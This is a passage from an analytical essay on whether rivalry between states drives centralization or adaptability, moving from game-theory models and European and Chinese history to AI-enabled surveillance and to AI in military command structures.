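In the original game, the gain from being ahead (A) and the loss from being behind (B) are both 3, so each state centralizes whatever the other does, and neither is strictly copying the other. A state copies its rival only if the loss from centralizing (C) is greater than A but less than B. Suppose A is only 1, B is still 3, and C is 2. Neither state now wants to centralize first, but each will follow the other. A leader who thinks the rival is more likely than not to centralize will do so too, so a false rumour can lead both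 states to centralize. Reliable information about the rival would prevent this, but it would not be enough in the original game, because each state would still gain by centralizing.

An agreement could work even in the original game if the states face each other year after year. Each could promise to stay decentralized until it catches the other cheating, and then to centralize for good. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until its rival finds out, and loses 2 a year from then on. If discovery takes one year, the agreement holds as long as leaders value each year at least a third as much as the one before. If discovery takes three years, the threshold rises to 69 per cent. Battleships are easy to count from a harbour, but outsiders may take years to learn who really makes the decisions in a foreign ministry or army.

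### Offsetting, imitating the surface and going without

In the game a state can only centralize or fall behind, but real states have other choices. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union countered American carriers with submarines and bombers armed with anti-ship missiles instead of trying to match the carrier fleet. An offset like this reduces B, the loss from being different. If B falls from 3 to 1 and the loss from copying stays at 2, the state no longer has a reason to copy.

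Other states copy the technology they can buy but not the institutions needed to use it well. By the 1890s China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships larger than any ship in the Japanese navy. But China had several regional fleets under different officials, and most of the others stayed out of the war with Japan in 1894 and 1895, in which the northern fleet was defeated. China had bought the ships without unifying its naval command, which shows that copying a technology need not centralize a state even when centralization would have helped. Brazil also bought new battleships but kept flogging its sailors. Within months of the first ship's arrival in 1910, the crews mutinied over the flogging and turned the guns towards Rio de Janeiro.

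Some states cannot copy their rivals at all. Turchin and colleagues note that China's rulers worked hard to get enough horses for their cavalry. The Aztecs had good weapons and armour but no pack animals, so they moved troops and supplies on foot, and they directly controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres.

A weaker state can also reach an agreement with a stronger one. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* (2020) models the bargains empires offered their neighbours, from paying tribute while remaining independent to becoming a province. Korea paid tribute to Ming China for about two centuries and kept its own king and officials. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, the Ming sent an army to help.

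## Cases where rivalry made states more adaptive

Many historians think that rivalry made European states more inventive and more responsive to their people. Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) makes the broadest version of this argument. The Roman Empire ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, but no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. Scheidel examines seven periods in which another empire on that scale might have arisen, from the Byzantine reconquests of the sixth century to Napoleon, and finds that no small, plausible change to events would have produced one. He concludes that the lasting absence of such an empire was the most important precondition for modern economic growth.

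A precondition may still not be sufficient. Southern India and Southeast Asia also lacked a recurring large empire, as Turchin (2020) points out in *The Great Escape*, a review of Scheidel's book, yet neither industrialised first. Rivalry could have made states more adaptive in several ways, some of which benefited Europe as a whole more than they benefited any one government.

### Exit, experiments and elimination

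People who can leave have some power over their ruler, because they take their skills and taxes with them. Merchants could choose between routes through different territories, which pushed down tolls, according to a Cato Institute review of Scheidel's book. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, well over 100,000 Protestants left, and within weeks the ruler of Brandenburg offered them land and tax relief. But the policy stayed in place, and French Protestants regained a legal status only in 1787, so the refugees' skills benefited France's rivals for a century.

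Independent governments can also try different things. Portugal's king rejected Christopher Columbus's plan to sail west to Asia, but Columbus took it to Spain, whose monarchs eventually paid for the voyage. The Ming court stopped China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and Chinese sailors had no other government to turn to. Jared Diamond uses this contrast to argue that disunity protected Europe from any one ruler's mistakes. Spain's decision did not make Portugal itself more adaptive, though, and the benefit shrinks if governments copy one another instead of trying their own ideas.

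Turchin thinks competition also discourages bad policy, through conquest and imitation. Rivals conquer states whose rulers, nobles and commoners fail to cooperate, as they did Poland-Lithuania, and the remaining states imitate the successful ones. European armies, for example, eagerly copied new cannon, drill and fortresses. Conquest raises the average performance of states by removing the worst, even if the survivors learn nothing. Imitation is better evidence of adaptive capacity, because a government has to notice a better method and give up an old one to adopt it.

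### Taxes and soldiers in exchange for a say

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly explained how war could make rulers listen to their people. A king who wants to fight needs money and men. Merchants can hide their money and peasants can run away or revolt, so taking what he needs by force is slow and expensive. Offering something in return, such as a legal right or an assembly that must approve taxes, is often cheaper. In 1297, while Edward I of England was campaigning in Flanders, his government promised not to levy certain taxes without common consent. An assembly with this power can ask for more concessions during the next war.

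Such an assembly can make a state more adaptive, because its members bring complaints from their districts and can refuse to pay for policies that have failed. After the British defeat at Yorktown in 1781, the House of Commons voted against continuing the offensive war in America, and the prime minister resigned within weeks.

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) gives tax figures that fit Tilly's account. In 1780 the Dutch Republic raised 228 grams of silver per person and England 172, while France raised 78 and Spain 59. The two countries with the strongest assemblies raised the most. They were also richer and had more trade, which is easier to tax than farming, so bargaining probably explains only part of the gap.

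Tainter thought it was probably no coincidence that forms of participatory government arose in ancient Greece, republican Rome and modern Europe, all places where similar states competed, though elsewhere in his work he treats rivalry as a ruinous spiral.

Rulers could also make bargains that harmed people who had no part in them. In 1653 the nobles of Brandenburg granted their ruler money for an army, and he confirmed their powers over the peasants. Tilly expected such bargains in regions with few rich cities, where a ruler needed landlords more than merchants. Turchin doubts that sharing power within states was important to Europe's development, although he accepts that competition between states was decisive. If he is right, Europe's inventiveness and its representative government had partly separate causes.

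These bargains did not keep decisions local either. Ko and colleagues note that much of the growth in central tax revenue came at the expense of local taxes, feudal dues and payments to the Church. Europe stayed divided into separate states, but power within them became more centralized. The European case therefore does little to refute the claim that rivalry leads to centralization. It is better evidence against the claim that centralization always lowers adaptive capacity, since Britain had one of the most centralized tax systems in Europe, yet its parliament could still end a failed war.

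### Divided Europe and unified China

Ko and colleagues also try to explain why China was united far more often than Europe, and what each gained as a result. Between AD 1 and 1800, a single government ruled China for 1,008 years. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 by 1300.

Their model treats a continent as a straight line with people spread evenly along it. Invaders attack one end or both, and the damage fades with distance. Each ruler chooses a capital and an army, and faces a revolt if too few people are safe. At a distance t from the capital, an army of size M has a strength of:

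M − βt²

Here β is how quickly strength fades with distance. An army of size M costs θM², where θ is a constant, so doubling its size quadruples its cost.

In a simplified example, the line has a length of 1, β is 4, θ is 1, and a frontier is safe if the army has a strength of 1 there. With invaders at one end only, an empire can put its capital on that frontier and needs an army of 1, which costs 1. With invaders at both ends, its best capital is in the middle, and it needs an army of 2, which costs 4. Two states with capitals a quarter of the way in from each end would each need an army of 1.25, and the two armies would cost about 3.1 in total. Threats from two sides therefore favour several states if strength fades quickly with distance.

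China's main threat came from nomads on the northern steppe. Its capital was Chang'an (modern Xi'an) or Beijing, both close to that frontier, for about 84 per cent of the years it was united between 221 BC and 1911. Europe faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies from different directions.

The model also implies that rivalry wastes money when there are no invaders, because rival states still arm against one another while an empire would need no army. When invaders come, those armies protect at least as much of the continent as an empire would, because an empire protects only enough people to prevent a revolt. European states did tax more heavily than China, taking an average of 58 grams of silver per person in 1750, compared with about 12 in China.

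In China, each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance of unification in the long run, and an average decade had 2.5 attacks. The statistical evidence covers only China, because counts of European states exist only at hundred-year intervals. The theory also fails to explain why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when outside threats had eased.

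China's population rose and fell more sharply than Europe's. It shrank by about 30 million, or roughly a third, during the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth century, and by up to a quarter when the Mongol dynasty fell. The Black Death caused Europe's only continent-wide population collapse after the fall of Rome. Some of China's recorded losses may reflect undercounting. Official records show the population falling from over 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty collapsed, but a modern estimate puts the second figure at 23 million. Ko and colleagues use the modern estimates, but any estimate is less certain when a single empire falls, because most of its record-keeping fails at once.

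This comparison is also more about resilience than adaptive capacity, because a continent with many armies can survive an invasion even if all its governments are slow to change course. Ko and colleagues suggest the two are connected, since skills die with the people who have them and repeated disasters would have interrupted innovation in China. They conjecture that such crises help explain why sustained growth did not begin there.

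### A tournament in gunpowder

Guns were one of Europe's clearest advantages, but competition by itself is too vague to explain that advantage. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, points out that gunpowder weapons came from China and that armies across Eurasia used them expertly. He argues that Europeans improved them furthest because their rulers were in a winner-take-all tournament in which they learned by fighting.

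In his model, two rulers compete for a prize, P. Each pays a fixed cost, b, to enter, for example to set up a navy or a tax system, and then decides how much military effort to make. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. If c₁ and c₂ are the two rulers' costs per unit of effort, the first ruler can expect to gain:

P × c₂² / (c₁ + c₂)² − b

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and entry costs 10. If a unit of effort costs each ruler 1, each expects to gain 15, so both enter and exert 25 units of effort each, which gives them many chances to learn. If a unit of effort costs the second ruler 3 instead, he would expect to lose 3.75 by entering, so he stays out. The first ruler then has nobody to fight and little reason to improve his guns.

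Steady improvement in gunpowder weapons therefore requires a valuable prize and evenly matched rivals against whom those weapons are effective. China often had no equally strong rival, and early guns were of limited use against its main enemies, who fought on horseback. Eighteenth-century India had many wars, but Hoffman argues that its rulers found it much harder to raise revenue.

China's experience after losing its main rival gives some support to the idea that rivalry makes states more adaptive. Ko and colleagues note that after the Qing dynasty conquered the last great nomadic power in 1755, its military spending fell in real terms until the 1850s. By then Britain had defeated it in the First Opium War. Rivals can keep a government alert, but mainly to whatever helps it win. Military rivalry did not stop Louis XIV, who had one of the most formidable armies in Europe, from driving out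 France's Protestants.

### When one rival wins

During China's Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BC, rival rulers rebuilt their governments, and thinkers developed Confucianism, Taoism and Legalism. The period ended in a centralized empire. Turchin cites the period as evidence that rivalry encourages innovation, along with research showing that Chinese gunpowder weapons later developed fastest when the country was divided.

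The state of Qin made the most effective reforms. From the mid-fourth century BC it weakened its hereditary nobles, registered its households, and taxed and conscripted them directly. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered its six main rivals. In 213 BC its government ordered the burning of many privately owned books, so the open competition of ideas ended soon after Qin's victory. The dynasty fell 15 years after unification. The Han dynasty that followed kept much of Qin's administration, but at first left large areas in the east to subordinate kings.

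Tainter observes that rivalry in China led to an ideology of good government and protection of the people, but not to participatory government, and suggests that the states may have been too large for it. The political scientist Victoria Hui emphasises how rulers paid for war. Qin built an administration that could draw on its whole population, while many European kings hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold public offices. These methods weakened the kings and left other people with power of their own. If she is right, Europe stayed divided partly because its rulers could not build an administration like Qin's.

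European rivalry also destroyed most of the competitors. Tilly estimated that the continent had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, so accounts of how competition helped European states mostly describe the survivors. This violent competition caused suffering up to the Second World War, as Stanford News (2019) acknowledges when introducing Scheidel's argument. Correcting mistakes by destroying the states that lose is even worse when the competitors have nuclear weapons.

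### If rulers no longer need their people

Tilly's bargain depends on rulers needing something their people can refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove that need. In their account, states serve people's interests partly because they rely on people's labour, taxes and military service. Governments invested in schools and extended political rights because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even dictators need police and troops who will obey them. In August 1991 a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which helped defeat the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev.

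If AI systems do most of the work, a government can get most of its revenue from the profits they generate. If AI systems also run surveillance and weapons, fewer people are in a position to refuse an order. Suppose a government raises 100 units of tax, 80 of them from workers, and workers who feel ignored would withhold a quarter of what they owe. Ignoring them would cost the government 20 units, so a concession that costs 10 is worth making. If workers pay only 20 of the 100 units, ignoring them would cost 5, and the government would save money by refusing the same concession.

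Tilly described kings who feared their neighbours and so had to offer their subjects something. A government with capable AI might respond to the same fear by replacing people with machines, in which case rivalry would have the opposite effect. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and co-authors (2024), who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", even if it is bad for people.

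The closest comparison is with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and less on taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that governments listen less when they need their citizens less, but researchers dispute how general this effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the harmful effect appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the needs that helped create them.

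The history of schooling is also weaker support than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan (2022), but she argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. Those governments did depend on people's cooperation, and they tried to secure it by changing what people believed.

Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection that markets, culture and the state would keep one another in check by arguing that these influences can work in either direction, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Fixing one problem may also create another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they now depend on the state for it. Pensioners already depend on the state in a similar way, and democratic governments rarely ignore them, because they vote. That protection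 lasts only as long as voters can remove a government, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could help a state predict and shut down protests.

The historical part of the argument is fairly solid, since rulers did trade rights for money and soldiers. The rest is conjecture, because no modern state has yet been able to do without most of its people's labour. The most extreme conclusion, that people could permanently lose their influence and even die out, also requires that no country finds a way to reverse the process.

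Other benefits of rivalry might last longer than the bargain over taxes. Governments could still try different policies, as long as they did not all buy the same AI systems. The threat of exit would still protect AI engineers and investors, but a government that did not need ordinary workers would lose little when they left. A country could keep people in its workforce, civil service and army, but it might fall behind rivals that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that limits on AI's influence would depend on international coordination.

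A state that no longer needed its people's taxes would not necessarily lose its adaptive capacity. Its rulers would still want to know when a policy was failing. But they would have less reason to tolerate the assemblies and independent officials who could warn earlier rulers of such failures, so they would need another way to learn of them.

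## AI surveillance and what rulers learn from it

Surveillance might let a ruler learn that policies are failing without listening to an assembly or an independent official. Cameras, phones and official records show where people go, whom they meet and what they write. They show much less about what people think of the government, which is often what a ruler most needs to know before changing policy.

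### The dictator's information problem

In the 1990s the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma." Dictators hold power through a mix of repression and loyalty, but repression makes loyalty hard to measure, because frightened people applaud as loudly as loyal ones. The economist Timur Kuran studied the same problem from the citizens' side. He called it "preference falsification" when people who fear punishment publicly express opinions they do not hold.

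Preference falsification can hide how close a country is to an uprising. Suppose ten people all dislike the government, but each will protest only after a certain number of others have done so. One needs nobody else, two need two others, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first person protests alone and nobody follows. But if one of the people who needed two others grows slightly angrier and needs only one, he joins the first protester. The person who still needs two then joins them, and the rest follow one by one until all ten are protesting. The day before, the ruler could not have seen any difference between the two situations.

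A ruler can also have the information and ignore it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers. Its reports in 1989 described growing discontent, but the party's leaders did little in response, and the Berlin Wall fell that November.

### Where the information goes

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes China's Golden Shield, a national police surveillance project. The Ministry of Public Security proposed it in 1998, and the central government paid for most of it. Each locality has a database of its residents, linked to a national network, and a list of people whom the police consider a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés and stations scan identity cards. If a blacklisted petitioner, someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities, books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the police in his home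 area, and they send officers to stop him.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems in six countries from design to use. The table lists three of them alongside the Golden Shield and the censorship software on Chinese social media.

| System | What goes in | What the software does | Who receives the output | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Shield, China | Identity scans, population records, online posts, street cameras | Matches people to a watch list and searches for keywords | Local police | Officers stop or detain people |
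| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Biometric, medical, utility, location and phone data | Flags people, mostly by simple fixed rules | Police and officials in Xinjiang | Questioning or detention |
| Sfera, Moscow metro | Passengers' faces, passport and city records | Identifies faces | Police | Arrests of protesters, some of them before public holidays |
| Flock Safety, United States | Vehicle number plates | Reads plates and checks them against crime databases | Local police, businesses and residents' associations | Police search for or stop vehicles |
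| Censorship software, China | Posts, images, videos and private messages | Blocks or flags content | Reviewers at the platforms | Reviewers decide the doubtful cases |

The censorship extends to private jokes. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that someone joked about the exchange to a colleague on the messaging app WeChat, but the colleague never received the message.

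Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, also points out that AI has not replaced human censors and may not have made control much cheaper. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic stability in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, likewise describes a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

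Information in China moves towards the centre. Local databases feed a national network, and since March 2022 the national internet regulator has required large platforms to register algorithms that could sway public opinion. But under the Golden Shield, local police receive the alerts and decide how to respond.

This arrangement can leave the central government knowing less about its own officials. People often travel to Beijing to complain about the authorities at home. Those authorities want to stop them because Beijing judges local officials partly by how well they keep the peace (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). The ticket alert makes this easier. A national system can therefore send more data to the capital while helping local officials block the complaints that would be most useful there.

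Something similar happened in Henan province in 2022, when customers of several rural banks could not withdraw their savings and planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling. The health-code system did not flag the misuse, and the city of Zhengzhou punished five officials only after the customers had complained publicly.

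Surveillance does not need a strong centre. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and the businesses and residents' associations that buy them own the data. Sania and colleagues argue that this ownership arrangement makes the network harder to regulate, because nobody is clearly responsible for abuse.

### Unrest, police contracts and new software

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of whether AI surveillance works. It matches 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts, including about 28,000 that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies.

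Police in China bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Areas with more unrest might have bought more for other reasons, such as faster economic growth. A second analysis therefore used only the unrest predicted by local weather, such as thunderstorms on days when people were protesting elsewhere in the country. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

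They then tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks did not reduce unrest, so the result is probably not just due to well-run areas adopting more new technology. However, the estimate of a quarter is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in two of its four versions.

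The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49 per cent. Such contracts also made companies three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because the government's purchases improve the software and the better software makes the government more secure.

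But fewer protests can leave Beijing with fewer warnings about local problems. Beraja and colleagues mention the argument that news of local unrest helps Beijing find out what local officials are hiding. If police use facial recognition to prevent a protest about stolen land, and nobody returns the land, Beijing loses one way of learning about the theft. The study's main analysis also excludes contracts with central and provincial governments, so it shows that local police became more effective but doesn't show that decisions moved to the capital.

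### More arrests and less welfare

In Xu's account, a local government that cannot tell its determined opponents from people who are mildly unhappy has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example with welfare payments and clinics. Once it can identify the determined opponents through surveillance, arresting them costs less. If this is right, better information leads dictatorships to treat their people worse.

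Chinese localities completed their Golden Shield systems at different times, so Xu could use data on about 2,860 counties to compare changes in places with and without one. To identify places that had completed the first phase, Xu used an award that the ministry gave about 40 prefectures in 2006. After 2005, counties in those prefectures increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more than other counties did. The two figures come from different methods, and the true effect should lie between them.

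The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties. Xu combined data on this rollout with records of 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a database of political prisoners. After the cameras were installed, a pilot county had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, which is large relative to the average of 0.13. The gap had closed by 2017. Police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or dissidents may have learned to hide.

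Welfare spending also grew more slowly where the first-phase systems were complete. The shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so a tight budget alone does not explain it. The pilot counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, though Xu found no clear effect on pupil numbers or welfare centres.

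The rise in arrests is more convincing than the other evidence because the ministry spread the pilot counties fairly evenly across the provinces, and earlier arrests did not predict which counties it chose. The prefectures that finished early may have had more ambitious police forces, whose budgets would have grown anyway, although their spending had previously followed a similar trend to that of the other prefectures. Xu also uses grain harvests as a sign of public investment, but harvests depend on much besides a county's budget.

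Xu's results suggest that governments used surveillance mainly to find out whom to arrest. If they had used it mainly to learn what people lacked, welfare spending should have risen in places where unrest was likely. Using surveillance for arrests makes a regime more secure but doesn't help it notice that a policy has failed.

### Can AI see past the fear?

In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI could turn central control of information from a weakness of dictatorships into their main advantage. Governments would collect vast amounts of data, learn what people wanted and use that knowledge to manipulate them. The argument has some merit, because people can lie about their opinion of the government more easily than they can disguise every journey, purchase and phone call.

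*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues almost the opposite, that AI can weaken autocrats by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) explains that officials whose careers depend on a statistic will manipulate it, and that software trained on the result will learn the manipulation. The software's mistakes can then produce data that seems to confirm them. Democracies have this problem too, but Farrell and his co-authors expect it to be worse in countries where few people can openly criticise the system.

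Suppose two districts are equally restless, but the police have recorded 51 incidents in one and 49 in the other. The software sends 80 per cent of patrols to the first district. If each patrol records the same number of incidents, that district will produce 80 per cent of next year's records, and the software will seem to have been right. A newspaper or a court might point out the mistake if the government allowed it.

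Farrell admits that the 2022 essay offered plausible claims more than proof. The best test so far is by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who applied a Chinese company's censorship model to 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Because people on Weibo already censor themselves, the model's training data had few examples of what they might say in a crisis. Training it on more Weibo posts barely helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly, though Law notes that this does not fully make up for the missing data. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem, meaning that the more a government represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they say.

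Newer language models may reduce this handicap because their training text comes from around the world and includes a lot of open criticism of governments. But Yang tested how well a model spots forbidden posts. Rulers could have a model that does this very well and still learn little from it about how many people privately agree with those posts.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that when real threats are rare, surveillance software flags many innocent people. Suppose software that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If police set a higher bar for suspicion, they will miss some of the real opponents. Cutting the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to one in 100,000 would reduce the number of innocent people flagged to about ten, so Anastasopoulos and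 Lian overstate their case when they write that no amount of computing can change this arithmetic. Such accuracy would be hard to reach, though, because there are few real cases to learn from and opponents change their habits. Some governments also care little about false alarms, as mass detention in Xinjiang shows.

China's covid policy is their main example of surveillance failing to keep a government in touch with its people. For nearly three years, health codes controlled who could travel or enter public places. In November 2022, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions. The protests were not the only cause, since the government had begun loosening some rules before they started and the economy was suffering. The reversal shows that a centralised government can abandon a failing policy quickly once it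 decides to. But even after years of tracking almost everyone's movements, the Chinese government let public anger build until people protested.

The fear that surveillance creates may also wear off. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk of disobeying.

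Even perfect data would not help a ruler whose advisers are afraid to interpret it honestly. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical study of autocracy, models how repression leads to this problem. Repression makes losing power more dangerous for the dictator, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and they are more likely to let him make a disastrous choice. This result is theoretical rather than measured, but it applies however good the surveillance is.

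AI therefore seems to help rulers most with gathering information about individuals they already know of. Police can use cameras to find a man whose photograph they already have. Cameras are much less useful for discovering that a policy has quietly angered millions of people, and they may make that anger harder to detect by frightening people into hiding it.

### Who buys the systems, and why

The available studies point mostly to causes other than rivalry for the spread of surveillance. If rivalry drove it, a government's purchases should follow its rivals' purchases. In China, police bought facial recognition after unrest in their own area. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar pattern abroad. China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature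 democracies to import the technology and to choose China as the supplier, especially after domestic unrest.

Beraja and colleagues' 2023 draft, which used data from 2008 to 2021, found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a version published by the Brookings Institution, adds that the pattern was strongest in countries that faced unrest or had little AI investment of their own.

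Imports of AI surveillance technology tend to coincide with a decline in elections and other institutions. In a Taipei Times (2024) article, the researchers do not say that AI caused the decline. They think the imports and the decline both result from a government's pursuit of more control. Such a government would want the technology even if no rival had it.

Suppliers and loans matter too. According to China Observers, Chinese products made up 51 per cent of surveillance technology imports in Africa in 2023 and 49 per cent in South-West Asia and North Africa. The European Union supplied 22 and 18 per cent respectively, and the United States between 3 and 5 per cent. China Observers attributes China's lead to soft loans, state support for industry and ready-made citywide systems. Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports* also describes the exports as driven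 both by China's foreign policy and companies and by conditions in the buying countries.

Most of these buyers, such as African cities that accept Chinese loans for cameras, are not competing with China, though their governments may be trying to keep up with neighbours. Rivalry may matter more among the sellers, since China and the United States both want to lead in AI and have reasons to help their companies win customers abroad.

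Trade figures also understate how much democracies use surveillance, because many of them buy from their own companies. For example, trade figures don't include Flock Safety's sales within the United States. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) reports that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, had partnerships with more than 1,300 American police forces before it paused its system for police requests in 2024. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition.

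Sania and colleagues expected the features that make surveillance oppressive to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found many of them in both. Authorities justified four of the six systems they studied on grounds of public safety or law enforcement, and a security crisis had preceded three of them. This again suggests that domestic needs drove adoption more than rivalry did, although six systems are too few to show a general pattern.

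Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which was designed to detect welfare fraud. In a pilot, the city found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag applications from non-Dutch citizens. It published the results and ended the project after a series of bias audits. Democracy does not guarantee this kind of correction, since the British and American systems are still spreading. Amsterdam had a small trial, outside evaluators and results that critics could read. An autocracy could arrange the same conditions but has less reason to.

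### Telling imitation from a shared need

Import data would not show why two neighbouring governments bought the same cameras in the same year. One may be copying the other, or both may be facing protests over food prices.

The two explanations make different predictions. If a government is copying a rival, it should buy soon after the rival does, even when it faces little unrest or crime and nobody has offered it a loan. It should respond more to its rival's purchases than to those of an equally close country with which it has no quarrel. It may also buy features of little use at home because the rival has them. If it is responding to unrest or crime, its purchases should follow those problems, whatever its rival does.

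Neighbouring states often face the same problems, so they may buy similar systems at about the same time without copying each other. A better test would use purchases that one state made for reasons its rival did not share. Suppose a country installs thousands of AI cameras because it is hosting a football World Cup, while its rival is hosting nothing and has had no increase in crime or protest. If the rival then orders a similar system, and comparable countries without such a rivalry do not, copying becomes the more likely explanation. Meeting minutes and tender documents could strengthen the case if they show officials worrying about falling behind.

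The trade studies do not make this comparison. For now, domestic unrest, cheap finance and eager suppliers explain the spread of AI surveillance better than competitive emulation does. An agreement between rivals to limit surveillance would therefore leave most of the demand.

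## AI in military command and who makes the decisions

States have more reason to copy a rival's command systems than its police cameras, because armies exist to fight other armies. A command system's live map can give lieutenants the general's information while also letting the general track what they are doing.

### Mission command

Many Western armies teach mission command, in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. Suppose a brigade commander orders a captain to hold a bridge until dawn so that the rest of the brigade can withdraw. The captain finds the bridge destroyed and the enemy gathering at a ford two kilometres away. She moves her company to the ford without asking, because she knows the order was meant to protect the withdrawal.

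Prussian officers developed mission command after Napoleon defeated their rigidly commanded army in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian General Staff from 1857 to 1888, taught that no plan is certain beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. An order carried on horseback might take hours to arrive and could be useless by then. The British and American armies adopted mission command in the 1980s, when they expected to fight a larger Soviet army that would jam their radios.

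Technology has weakened some of these reasons. A general who can watch the ford on live video doesn't need to wait for a messenger. But he may have forty companies to watch, and the captain still knows better how tired her soldiers are.

Earlier technology moved decisions both up and down the chain of command. In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld described American company commanders in Vietnam who fought on the ground while their battalion, brigade and division commanders circled overhead in helicopters, one above another. In 2009 the political scientist Peter Singer described a general who watched drone video for two hours and then personally chose the size of the bomb. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American special operations forces in Iraq, had similar video but shared intelligence widely and let lower-ranking officers approve raids. The number of raids rose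 from 18 in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006, but his force also gained people and aircraft, so delegation explains only part of the increase.

### From sensor to action

Suppose a drone films two vehicles beside a barn. The table traces the drone's report through an AI-enabled command system and shows how an army could set up each step to move the decision up or down the chain of command.

| Step | What the software does | Set up so that a general directs the platoon | Set up so that the platoon acts alone |
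|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Finds the vehicles in the video | Headquarters steers the drone and sees the alert first | The platoon flies its own drone |
| Fusing | Combines the video with satellite images, radio intercepts and soldiers' reports on one map | Headquarters keeps the full map | Every unit sees the full map, including its neighbours |
| Proposing | Ranks targets and suggests plans | Staff choose among targets along the whole front | The platoon gets options that suit its own weapons and the brigade's aim |
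| Approving | Displays the evidence and records the decision | Each strike waits for a senior officer | Senior officers set limits beforehand and the platoon decides within them |
| Acting | Passes the task to a weapon and checks the result | Headquarters assigns the weapon | The platoon uses its own weapon or asks a neighbour directly |

Data fusion pools information whether or not decision-making authority has moved, so a shared map does not show that it has. The rules for approval are much better evidence of who makes the decisions.

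AI could also change how many levels of command an army needs. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 podcast interview that armies have squads, platoons and companies mainly because human attention is limited. A force of 10,000 needs six levels if each leader can direct five subordinates, but would need only three if software let each leader direct 22. Removing the middle levels could leave more decisions to the people at the bottom, because no general can closely supervise thousands of them, or it could let software carry out the general's decisions in detail.

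### Maven and the American command network

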